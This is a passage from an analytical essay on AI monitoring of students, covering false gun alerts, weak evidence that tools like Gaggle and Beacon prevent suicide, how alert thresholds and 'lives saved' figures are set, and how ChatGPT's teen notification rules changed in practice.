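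The complaint also says the inspector general found that more than 99 percent of the district's Omnilert alerts were false positives needing no police response. The Baltimore Banner describes the finding more narrowly, saying that fewer than 1 percent of alerts required staff to notify the police. An alert can be correct without needing the police, for example if the system detects an officer's own gun. Most of the alerts were very probably false, but the narrower finding doesn't establish the exact share. A police response doesn't prove that an alert was right either. Officers responded to another alert at the county's Parkville High School in 2025 and found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

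All four students are Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targets students of colour. The investigation concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyses moving objects and doesn't consider race. This is weak evidence, because a detector that is never given a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin. Only a comparison of its error rates across skin tones would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

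### Why a correction can arrive too late

At Kenwood, the cancellation went to the fifteen people who had received the alert. Ten of them were in the police department, and one police employee had helped to cancel the alert. The warning still reached the precinct, because Smith passed it to the school officer, who passed it on by phone. Each time someone forwards a warning like this, it reaches a person who isn't on the system's list, so the system can't notify them if the alert is cancelled.

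The warning also sounded more certain as people passed it along. Omnilert had detected an object that might be a gun and sent the image for review. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. They had no estimate of how likely the report was to be true, and apparently no indication that it came from a camera system that was nearly always wrong. An officer who expects an armed suspect will behave very differently from one checking a doubtful image.

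Sending an alert to more people makes it less likely that everyone will overlook a real gun, but more likely that someone will act on a false alarm after it has been cancelled. Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 1 in 10,000 chance of calling the police about a cancelled alert. If their mistakes are independent, about 1 in 670 cancelled alerts will lead to a call, compared with about 1 in 3,300 if there are only three recipients. Staff in Baltimore County have received thousands of alerts since 2023, so even 15 people this careful would probably cause a few unnecessary police responses.

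The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district could also send gun alerts only to its security team and not to principals, which would probably have prevented the armed stop at Kenwood. This might delay the warning to a principal near a real gunman, though the security team could phone the school as soon as it confirmed the threat.

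Another safeguard would be to require anyone who calls the police about an alert to check its current status first, and to require the dispatcher to ask. When staff cancel an alert, someone could also phone the precinct directly. If the alert is for a possible gunman, these checks would have to take seconds. There was plenty of time at Kenwood, where the reviewers needed about two minutes and the principal made her report 11 minutes after they had finished.

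Alerts about writing are harder to correct than alerts about images. Three people could look at the Kenwood image and see that there was no gun. To understand the Tennessee girl's joke, someone had to read the conversation and preferably talk to her or her friends. Her parents say they couldn't reach her until the next day.

Deleting a threat may not help a student either. At a West Palm Beach arts school that was testing Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it, according to a student journalist who interviewed the teacher. The software had already captured the words, and the students "were taken away like five minutes later".

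## Whether monitoring prevents harm

Schools accept false alarms, the outing of students and needless police visits because they believe monitoring saves lives. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), by Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, examined whether it does, drawing on existing research and interviews with dozens of school staff, parents and others. They found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, as quoted by Bryan and Lurye (2025) in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*.

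According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health care providers said in the interviews that the software had found students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would have missed. The researchers also heard about harm. In an essay for Time, they mention a student with a mental health problem whom a school suspended instead of sending to a counsellor. They also point out that no study had followed flagged students to learn what happened to them.

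Experts were not much more confident a year or two later. In RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Jessica Welburn Paige, one of the report's lead authors, still saw only "limited systematic evidence" that the programs work. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics called the technology promising but said there wasn't enough data on how well it identifies students at risk.

The academy also listed targeted help for these students as a potential benefit, citing Adrian, Coifman and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*. That study can't show such a benefit because Adrian and colleagues measured only whether people found the tool acceptable and usable. Nine school employees tried a prototype dashboard filled with dummy data, and 111 students gave their views on the idea.

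### Youth suicide in counties with Beacon

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, compares 65 counties that had sustained use of Beacon with 1,236 control counties from 2018 to 2022. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties, and the gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

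The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Here is how it works with invented numbers, in youth suicides per 100,000 a year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with the software | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Counties without it | 8 | 9.5 | +1.5 |

The suicide rate fell by 1 in the counties with the software and rose by 1.5 elsewhere over the same period. Assuming it would have risen by the same amount without the software, the rate in those counties would have reached 9.5. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, which makes the rate about 26 percent lower than it would have been. The same gap could appear if suicides in the software counties had not fallen and those elsewhere had risen more.

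The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one group always having a higher rate, but not a difference that arises during the study. Its estimate therefore depends on the assumption that without the software, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

Researchers usually test this assumption by checking whether the groups followed similar trends for several years beforehand, which is difficult here. GoGuardian launched Beacon in February 2019 (GoGuardian, 2019), so 2018 is the only full year of data before the product went on sale. Including 2019 gives two full years before the pandemic, which show only one year-to-year change, too little to establish a pattern.

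#### Other reasons the counties might differ

A district that keeps a monitoring product for years is likely to differ from one that never buys it or soon cancels. It may have more money, a more stable administration or enough counsellors to make the alerts useful. If it expanded its mental health services at the same time, Beacon's estimated effect would include the effect of that expansion. Adjusting for demographics and region wouldn't correct for this. The similar rates before the pandemic do make it less likely that the Beacon counties had simply returned to normal after a few unusually bad years.

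The pandemic is a bigger problem, since it disrupted schools unevenly just as the comparison began. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2024) found that teenage suicides rise when students attend school in person. Districts that taught remotely for longer relied more on school laptops and may have been more likely to keep monitoring them. Their students could then have had a lower suicide rate in early 2021 because they were at home, whether or not anyone monitored their searches. Remote teaching would explain less of a gap in 2022, when nearly all schools were open.

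The national crisis line 988 opened in July 2022. Over the next two and a half years, suicides among young people were 11 percent below projections, with the sharpest drops in states that answered more 988 calls, the Miami Herald reports. The projections extended trends from death records going back to 1999, according to AJMC (2026). The hotline overlaps with only the last six months of the Beacon data, so it can't account for much of the gap. The drop is still a useful comparison, because the effect that the preprint suggests for Beacon is more than twice as large.

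#### Whether 26 percent is plausible

The study measures suicide across whole counties, but Beacon covers only students in the districts that use it, and it can detect only what they write or look up on monitored accounts and devices. Suppose it covers half of a county's young people and flags half of the covered students who would otherwise die by suicide. Even if adults saved every flagged student, the county's youth suicide rate would fall by only 25 percent. A fall of 26.4 percent would require wider coverage or better detection, as well as an extraordinarily successful response from adults.

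The control counties probably had monitoring too. In January 2020, GoGuardian offered a free version of Beacon to every customer of its web filter. Sumner and colleagues report that Bark's free school service was in more than 2,600 districts by early 2021. If these products prevent suicides, they should have lowered the rate in the control counties too, narrowing the gap. The true effect could therefore be larger than the study suggests, but the study's figure is already implausible, and a larger one would be harder to believe.

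A small number of deaths can also make the estimate imprecise. Suppose each of the 65 counties had 5,000 young people, with one suicide a year per 10,000. A single death would raise a county's annual rate from zero to 20 per 100,000. The expected total across all 65 counties would be 65 deaths over two years, and a 26 percent reduction would lower it to about 48. With so few deaths, the result would be compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. Larger counties would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be biased if the groups' suicide rates would have diverged anyway.

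The researchers warn that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) repeated that caution to its customers but called the method "rigorous" and said the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role. In September, a GoGuardian press release listed the 26 percent under Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives". Next to it was an estimate of students protected from harm that, according to a footnote, counts students the company alerted schools about. The release also gives the preprint a different title. Neither document names the researchers or the study's funder. A footnote to the May announcement begins "We analyzed", which may mean that GoGuardian staff took part in the study, or only that somebody adapted a sentence from it.

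The preprint justifies running a better test, and it is evidence against the idea that monitoring makes youth suicide much more common. But it isn't a sound basis for telling a school board to expect a quarter fewer deaths.

### Two suicides a year, then none

GoGuardian also cites the school district in Neosho, Missouri. According to The Pitch, the district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020 and had none for four years afterwards.

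Chance is a more plausible explanation than it first appears. If the risk had stayed at two deaths a year and each death were independent of the others, the probability of four years without any would be about 1 in 3,000, but suicides are not independent. *Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers*, a 2026 working paper based on records from South Carolina, finds that a peer's suicide raises a student's probability of a self-harm diagnosis by nearly 50 percent. Deaths from assaults and traffic accidents have no comparable effect.

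Clusters make both terrible years and quiet years more common. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of Neosho's suicides came in clusters of four, with one cluster every two years on average. The average would still be two deaths a year, but the probability of four years without a suicide would rise to about 1 in 7.

The average of two may also reflect an unusually bad period. A district is most likely to look for new software after several deaths, and the following years would probably have fewer even if it bought nothing. GoGuardian can also choose which of its many customers to publicise. Among 1,000 districts that average one suicide a year, about 18 would have none for four years by chance alone.

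GoGuardian has said that Neosho once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average, which shows how unstable such figures are. If the national rate is one death per 10,000 young people a year, two deaths in a year would be 30 times the average only in a district of about 670 students. Neosho's district is several times that size, so the company must have used a different count of deaths or a national average that includes much younger children.

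The national trend can't explain the improvement. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* puts the recent peak for ages 10 to 24 in 2021, during Neosho's years without a suicide. Local changes might explain it. Tracy Clements, the counsellor who found pills at a student's home, had started a community mental health task force before the software arrived. Clements credits that work as well as the software, because it had taught students coping skills and where to find help. GoGuardian also mentions "community initiatives" in its press release.

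Clements thinks Beacon finds students earlier than the district's other methods, including sociable, successful ones who hide their distress, because "kids are more honest with Google". The alert about the lethal dose may well have prevented a death. But it's impossible to say how many other deaths were avoided because of Beacon, the task force or luck.

No single district could determine whether monitoring prevents suicides by counting them. At one death per 10,000 students a year, a trial would need to follow about 2 million students with the software and 2 million without it for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 26 percent reduction. It would need more students if researchers randomly assigned whole districts, because students in the same district are alike in many ways.

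A trial that measured suicide deaths would have to be huge, but GoGuardian says Beacon supports millions of students, so a large vendor could attempt one by introducing its product in some districts a year earlier than in others. A trial that measured suicide attempts and emergency visits could be much smaller, because these are far more common than deaths. Researchers have already randomised schools to test other suicide prevention programmes, as in the European SEYLE trial that Sumner and colleagues cite.

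### Predicting later alerts

The Bark study sometimes suits what vendors want to show better, because it looks at individual students rather than counties. Sumner and colleagues, who worked for Bark and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, studied 1,362 young people whose school accounts Bark monitored in 2019–20. Of these, 227 had triggered a severe alert, meaning they had written about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or act of self-harm. The researchers matched each of the 227 with five students at the same school who had used their accounts about as much.

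The researchers then looked at what Bark had detected before the severe alerts. Cyberbullying, for example, made up 1.97 percent of the online activity of students who later triggered a severe alert, compared with 0.96 percent for other students. The study covered eight kinds of warning sign, including depression, profanity, violence and sexual content. The odds of a severe alert were about 79 times as high for a student with at least five of these signs as for a student with none.

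Bark's software supplied both the warning signs and the outcome, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds that Bark can identify suicidal students in advance. Today's reading on a bathroom scale predicts tomorrow's very well, even if the scale is two kilos off. Similarly, a student who writes bluntly or uses dark slang may trigger several kinds of alert, including the severe one, without being in more danger than a classmate who writes less.

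Bark's reviewers checked the severe alerts, and Sumner and colleagues put their accuracy above 95 percent, which makes the alerts better than raw flags. But the reviewers saw what students had written, not what happened to them, and the researchers had no hospital records or other measure of health. So the study can't show how many of the 227 were in danger, or how many students in danger Bark missed. It also wasn't designed to test whether the alerts helped anyone.

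Even if the 79-fold increase in odds is accurate, a severe alert can still be rare. If one in 20,000 students with no warning signs later triggered one, only about 0.4 percent of students with five or more warning signs would do so. The study is more useful as evidence that severe alerts often follow a mixture of milder ones. A school that already uses the software therefore has some reason to look at the pattern of alerts and not just the latest message.

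### What people do after an alert

An alert can prevent harm only if somebody responds well. The best evidence of how people respond is the survey of parents who use MMGuardian, the phone app described earlier. Burke and colleagues analysed answers from the 217 parents who were concerned by an alert, most of whom filled in the survey within two days of the alert. Of these parents, 32 percent had not previously known about the risk.

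Many of the parents did what a clinician would recommend. About three-quarters asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, and around a third searched the home for dangerous items and locked them away. The second result is probably the most important in the survey, because there is good evidence that keeping lethal means out of reach prevents suicides. An alert that leads a parent to lock up the medicine cabinet could save a life even if the software's estimate of the urgency is wrong.

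However, almost a third of the parents limited their child's use of a phone or other device. Burke and colleagues warn that a child may see this as punishment and be less willing to confide in a parent next time.

Seventy-two percent of parents said the alert had brought them closer to their child, but about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them. Both could be true in the same family. The researchers didn't ask the children, and a few days after an alert is too soon to know whether a child will hide things more carefully.

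Because Burke and colleagues left out unconcerned parents, the survey can't show what share of alerts are correct. The parents also weren't typical. Three-quarters of their children had already received professional mental health support, and more than half of the parents had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves. They had also chosen the app and paid for it, whereas a school's alert may reach a family that didn't know about the monitoring and doesn't know what to say to the child.

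Susan Enfield, former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, told Bryan and Lurye that a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote about her situation knowing that a staff member was reading. Enfield called it "that student's way of asking for help". KNKX's *WA school districts monitoring thousands of students 24/7* (2025) reports that the student was shy and that what she typed got her access to support. Highline has since stopped using Gaggle.

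This is good evidence that an alert can help a child in serious trouble. It is weaker evidence for secret or little-known monitoring, since the student used the software to send a message. A form that went straight to a counsellor might have worked as well, although a child under someone's control may find it safer to type into a school document than to be seen asking for help.

Other students react to monitoring by writing less. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook, even questions about her period, after she found out about Gaggle. A Vancouver counsellor who considers Gaggle good at detecting suicide and self-harm said that students find a workaround once they know it flags them. Some will use a private phone. But if a student has no other device and stops looking for help, the monitoring has made things worse in a way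 that won't appear in its alerts.

Individual failures and rescues prove little about the overall effect of monitoring. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying, although the district used Gaggle. Federal investigators found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. In those cases people had already told the school about the harassment, so better detection wouldn't have been enough.

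### The price of one counsellor

Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle costs $328,036, about the price of one extra counsellor. That is roughly $109,000 a year, or $50 for each of the nearly 2,200 students who were the subject of an alert in a year. If even one in a hundred of those students was in serious danger and got help they wouldn't otherwise have received, the contract would cost about $5,000 per student helped, which most districts would consider money well spent.

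The monitoring contract doesn't cover the time staff spend responding to alerts. A counsellor who spends six hours a day with students has 1,080 hours in a 180-day school year. If staff spent one hour on each student with an alert, they would use up two counsellors' working year. The monitoring would then cost about three times the contract price, and most of that cost would be time taken from other students. The burden may be lighter in practice, since one Vancouver counsellor reported only three or four alerts a month, and some alerts take a few minutes to dismiss.

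An extra counsellor couldn't find every student at risk by meeting them all, because 1,080 hours divided among Vancouver's 22,000 students is less than three minutes each. The counsellor could instead give students a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and meet those whose answers were worrying. Researchers have at least tested whether asking these questions causes harm. *Feasibility of School-Based Identification of Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, found two studies that compared students who were asked about suicide with students who weren't. Neither found a significant difference in distress or suicidal thoughts.

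Students can lie on questionnaires, and monitoring might identify some of those who do. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35 to 43 percent of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents. Some of them might also hide it on a questionnaire but type it into a search engine, while others would answer a counsellor's question honestly but never write about it on a school account. Nobody has compared questionnaires and monitoring in the same schools, so it isn't known which finds more students or how many both would miss.

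Whether the $109,000 is better spent on software or a counsellor probably depends on how many counsellors a district already has. If students wait weeks for an appointment, hiring a counsellor would do more good, because the school already knows about students it isn't helping. If counsellors have time to follow up, software that finds even a few more students in danger could be worth more than another counsellor.

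## How the goal of protection is turned into rules and scores

Before software can flag a student, someone has to turn the aim of protection into a target, categories, labels and a threshold, which is called value specification. A counsellor can try to protect a student without defining protection at all. The specification can be wrong even if the detector applies it without mistakes.

In September 2021, a Minneapolis student named Teeth Logsdon-Wallace wrote about an earlier suicide attempt for a class assignment and explained how music had helped him cope. *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022) reports that Gaggle's software flagged the assignment to a school counsellor. Logsdon-Wallace's mental health had improved by then, and he called the alert a violation of his privacy. The software had hardly malfunctioned, since the assignment was about suicide and a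 past attempt is among the strongest warning signs of another. The alert followed from a series of decisions about what the software should look for.

### From wellbeing to an alert

A student's wellbeing includes friendships, privacy and being able to trust a teacher. Schools buy monitoring software for a narrower purpose, to reduce the risk of suicide and violence. Gaggle told US senators that its service aims to do "one thing and one thing only", namely to prevent students from harming themselves or others. With that target, Logsdon-Wallace's recovery matters only if it lowers his risk, and his trust in the teacher doesn't matter. The district chooses this target when it signs the contract, but the vendor has already built the product around it.

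Samir Passi and Solon Barocas studied choices of this kind in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The team's client wanted better sales leads for car dealers, and the team ended up predicting people's credit scores, partly because it could get data on them. Passi and Barocas found that teams negotiate how to translate a goal into a prediction task as they work, rarely with ethical questions explicitly in mind. They argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on this translation as on the finished model. A district that compares vendors only on accuracy overlooks how each vendor translated the goal of protecting children into something to predict.

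Nobody can observe a student's risk directly. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach call such things unobservable constructs, which people have to infer from something they can observe. They trace many of the harms of automated systems to mismatches between the construct and what is used to infer it. Monitoring companies infer risk from what students type. They therefore miss a student who is in danger but types nothing, and mistake a curious child who searches for "how to die", like the pupil in Delaware, for one in danger. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, a service called Social Sentinel flagged a basketball coach's message to players because it said "Friday morning is shooting."

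Vendors seem to rely on typed words because they can easily collect them from school accounts, not because anyone decided that text was the best evidence of risk. They can't collect information about a student's sleep or appetite, or about what worries the student's friends.

Next, people sort the text into categories. In 2021, Gaggle's reviewers labelled items as either "concerning" or "not relevant". The company trained its models on an average of 45 million labelled items, tested them on another 25 million and replaced them every four to eight weeks. The models therefore learned which texts a reviewer would find concerning, and a good test result showed that their labels matched the reviewers'. Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measure predicts the outcomes it should, but Gaggle could not do this because schools did not tell it what happened to specific students.

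The labels depend on the moderators' judgment. Keierleber interviewed eight former Gaggle moderators. Most of the company's moderators were contractors who earned about $10 an hour and faced pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Molly McElligott, an employee, said that managers judged moderators against the managers' own opinions of what was concerning. McElligott once raised an item that suggested trafficking or sexual abuse and was told it was less serious than she thought. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, accepted that there are grey areas but said they don't involve the most urgent cases.

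The GoGuardian plan a school pays for also affects which categories it gets. Beacon has nine categories, five for suicide and self-harm and four for threats and violence. The Starter version, which comes with GoGuardian's web filter, includes only one of them, Active Planning. At a school with that version, a student who writes "I want to die" without mentioning a plan may not trigger an alert.

Finally, the software or a reviewer turns the labelled items into a score or an alert, which can make very different things look alike. BuzzFeed News' *Revealed* describes how Gaggle did this in 2019. A dashboard ranked students under "Top Concerns" by how often they had broken the company's rules. In 17 districts, profanity accounted for about 80 percent of the posts flagged in a school year. A student who swore constantly could therefore rank above one who had written seriously about dying, but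 only once. Under a "three strike rule", Gaggle could report a student to administrators for swearing three times.

### What a threshold assumes

The threshold is how likely danger has to be before the software raises a flag. In principle, the right threshold follows from how much harm is done by flagging a child who is safe and by missing one who is in danger.

Let *p* be the probability that a student is in danger. *C_FP* is the cost of a false alarm, and *C_FN* is the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an alert would have prevented. If the system raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*, because the alert is false with probability 1 − *p*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *C_FN*. An alert is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first:

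*p* × *C_FN* > (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C_FP* ÷ (*C_FP* + *C_FN*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any student whose probability of danger is above 1 percent. A false alarm does more damage if the police respond to alerts. If that makes a miss only 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

The result also depends on whose burdens the district counts. A false alarm takes up some staff time, but it may also put the student through a frightening hour in an office, lose them a parent's trust or expose a secret. If nine-tenths of the burden falls on the student and the district counts only its own tenth, a miss looks 990 times worse than a false alarm instead of 99, and the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent.

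In the imaginary district of 10,000 students, 20 are in acute danger. Suppose the software can sort the students into 50 with a 20 percent chance of being in danger, 300 with a 2 percent chance, 2,000 with a 0.2 percent chance, and the rest with practically none.

| Costs included | Threshold | Students flagged | In danger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The district's only | 0.1% | 2,350 | 20 | 2,330 |
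| The district's and the student's | 1% | 350 | 16 | 334 |
| Both, and the police respond | 10% | 50 | 10 | 40 |

By ignoring the harm false alarms do to students, the district settles on a lower threshold, which finds four more students in danger and raises 1,996 more false alarms. If each false alarm counts as a loss of one unit, the extra alarms add 1,996 units of loss, while finding the four students prevents 396. But the district counts only about 200 of the 1,996 units, so the lower threshold appears to prevent more loss than it causes.

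Real products rarely give schools a probability. A counsellor can't tell from a level such as Securly's "Critical" whether the chance of danger is 2 percent or 60 percent. But any threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. If only one in 50 of the weakest alerts a school accepts is correct, the school is acting as if missing a child in danger were at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

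Vendors have good reason to favour a low threshold, because a district may cancel its contract if the software misses a suicide, while the students it wrongly flags aren't the customers. Gaggle told the senators that its algorithms and training aimed to find "as many of these concerning incidents as possible". Taken literally, that goal gives false alarms no weight, so the formula sets the threshold at zero.

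Human reviewers are supposed to bring the harm done by false alarms back into the decision, and Gaggle said they ensure that false alarms don't reach schools. But a company spokeswoman told Keierleber that the contractors who see an item first pass it on if there is "any possible doubt". Stopping false alarms therefore depends largely on the small team of employees who see the item next.

### When a death is at stake

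Patterson told Keierleber that Gaggle's algorithm errs on the side of caution because district leaders are "so concerned about students". This can be a reasonable choice, because death is irreversible and an unnecessary conversation with a kind counsellor takes ten minutes. If a miss is 10,000 times worse than that conversation, the probability threshold for an alert should be about 0.01 percent, and a system whose alerts are nearly always wrong may still be worth having. Some parents make the same choice when they pay for MMGuardian, whose suicide alerts are deliberately sensitive.

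Andy Meyer, a high school principal in Vancouver, Washington, told The Hechinger Report, "I don't think we could ever put a price on protecting students." His view is understandable, but a school that would do anything to avoid missing a student at risk would have to interview every student every day. No school does, so every school has put some limit on what it will do to avoid a miss, even if nobody has worked out what that limit is.

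The risk of death is also a weaker argument for accepting false alarms when the category is broad. On the figures given earlier, about 2,000 of every 10,000 high school students have seriously considered suicide, and about one young person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so missing a student who has had suicidal thoughts usually doesn't mean missing a death. It may still mean leaving a miserable child without help, which is bad enough to justify some false alarms, but far fewer than preventing a death would justify.

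The harm counted against a miss also includes only what an alert would have prevented. If adults can avert one in ten of the deaths they are warned about, a miss that was rated 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm becomes only 1,000 times as bad. Where counsellors are already busy, the time they spend on false alarms can cause the misses that a low threshold is meant to avoid.

Sending an alert in doubtful cases is easiest to defend when a student has written down a specific plan and a counsellor with free time will respond. An alert based on a vague label needs much stronger evidence if it will send a police officer to the student's home.

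### How the companies count lives saved

Mollenkamp notes that vendors, citing their own alert data, say their products have saved thousands of lives. The best-known figure comes from Gaggle's *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students*, which estimates that the company's alerts saved 5,790 students from 2018 to 2023.

In *Saving Students' Lives*, a post on the company's website, Yoegel (2017) says that in the previous summer, Gaggle's own reviewers of student content had started counting the lives they saved. By April, the count for the school year had reached 122.

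Two years later, Gaggle explained its method to BuzzFeed News. In 2018–19, it flagged 52,000 references to suicide or self-harm and considered 6,000 of them serious enough to call the school immediately. It counted 722 of those cases as a "life saved". A case qualified if the district reported that a life had been saved, or if there was a definite written plan that included the means, time, place and reason.

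Some of these cases are probably as serious as they sound. In Gaggle's letter to the senators, a principal in Keene, Texas, describes racing to the school one Friday evening to find a phone number after an alert about a girl. The girl's mother reached her just as she was about to swallow a bottle of pills.

But a written plan counts even if nobody learns what happened next. Schools don't send Gaggle data about specific students, so the company probably had to judge many of the 722 from the text. Most people who make a plan don't die by suicide, and some families or schools may already have known.

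The totals reported as "lives saved" are too high to be deaths prevented. Gaggle covers about 6 million students, and at one suicide per 10,000 young people a year, about 600 of them would be expected to die. Gaggle claims to have helped save 1,088 lives in 2024–25. For that to be literally true, its students would have to be nearly three times as likely to die by suicide without Gaggle as young people in general. The figure makes more sense as a count of students who seemed to be in serious danger. That could still represent a lot of good, but a school board would take "lives saved" to mean deaths prevented.

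GoGuardian's count is simpler and weaker. In September 2025, the company said that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. That figure, mentioned earlier, counts the students it alerted schools about up to July 2024, so a pupil who was never in danger could be counted as protected from harm. GoGuardian repeated the figure in a 2026 product sheet without the word "estimated". Beacon raised more than 122,000 Active Planning alerts in 2025 alone, so the 18,623 students must come from a much smaller selection of alerts, perhaps those its staff escalated.

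#### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, short hospital waiting times are a reasonable sign of good care until a hospital starts keeping patients in ambulances to delay the start of their recorded wait.

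GoGuardian's figure is especially easy to inflate, because almost any lowering of the alert threshold would increase it. If Beacon sent schools an alert about every student, harm to all of them would count as "prevented". Gaggle's definition is harder to satisfy, but Gaggle advertises the total and its own workers decide whether a plan is definite. Patterson told Keierleber that the team talks about "lives saved" at every meeting. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the metrics behind the 5,790 figure "shaky" and points out that Gaggle designed them itself.

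There is no sign in the numbers that Gaggle has stretched its definition of a life saved. In 2020–21, it made 20,085 emergency calls of all kinds and claimed at least 1,400 lives saved, or about 7 percent of calls. In 2024–25, it made 26,855 calls and claimed 1,088 lives saved, or about 4 percent. If Gaggle were padding the count, that share would more likely have risen.

The greater danger is that these figures shape what the companies improve. A change that produces more urgent alerts can raise the count within weeks, but one that spares students from being outed or helps a school respond more gently does not raise it and might lower it.

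### Students change what they write

Students also change their behavior in response to monitoring. Keierleber reports that in a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, more than half of students said monitoring kept them from sharing their true thoughts or ideas online, and 80 percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project says that students also report avoiding research on mental health. The effect can extend well beyond what the software was meant to find. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped looking up questions about her period.

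Schools want some of this caution, and Patterson argues that a school's computers aren't the place for unlimited free expression. The 80 percent presumably includes students who no longer search for pornography in class, but the survey answers don't separate them from students who need information about depression and are afraid to look for it.

Self-censorship removes the evidence the software depends on. In the imaginary district, the software raised about 116 alerts, of which 16 were right. If half of the students in danger switch to a private phone, it will find eight of them instead of 16, while the roughly 100 false alarms continue. Precision falls from 14 percent to about 7 percent, but staff would hardly notice because the number of alerts falls only from 116 to 108.

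If safe students also become more careful, the total may drop much further, and the school could easily mistake this for an improvement in students' mental health. Tests of the software may also miss the problem. A company that trains and tests its models on text from monitored accounts will have no examples from students who have stopped using those accounts to confide, so measured accuracy can stay high while the software finds fewer of the students who need help.

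A few students instead write something because they know an adult will see it, as the possible trafficking victim near Seattle did. Because that message was deliberate, it was probably better evidence than an ordinary flagged sentence. Monitoring therefore affects the data differently depending on whether students expect help or trouble from the adult who reads their writing.

### OpenAI's rule for teenagers

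Schools and their vendors seldom publish the value judgments behind their settings. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published some of its own in September 2025. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers.

Altman announced a system that would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treat them as under 18 when in doubt. If an under-18 user had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

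The statement also avoids the problem of fiction. ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but it shouldn't discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. The tenth-grader who invented Mara's letter would have to write the story without ChatGPT.

Even this unusually clear rule did not settle the threshold. Altman's trigger for contacting parents was suicidal ideation, and about a fifth of high school students have had serious suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, promised notifications when a teenager was in "acute distress", which is much rarer. A company following either version could sincerely say it puts safety first.

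#### How the rule changed in 2026

OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the person's stated age. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside verification company. OpenAI published no error rates with the announcement, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teenage version.

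OpenAI then added more reasons for contacting parents. In July, it said it would notify parents with linked accounts if their child broke its rules on violence, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. In August, it launched a set of protections called ChatGPT for Teens and added notifications about eating disorders. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says parents receive notifications in "limited high-risk situations". This wording suggests a higher bar than Altman's "suicidal ideation", although the rule now covers more subjects than in 2025.

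The August announcement doesn't mention contacting the authorities, but OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals involved teenagers or whether it tried to contact their parents first.

#### How it performed

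The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. No parent received an alert, even after conversations of up to an hour. In one conversation, a tester described needing a plan to "end it" (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

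Fowler, who took part in the project, counts four alerts across the broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

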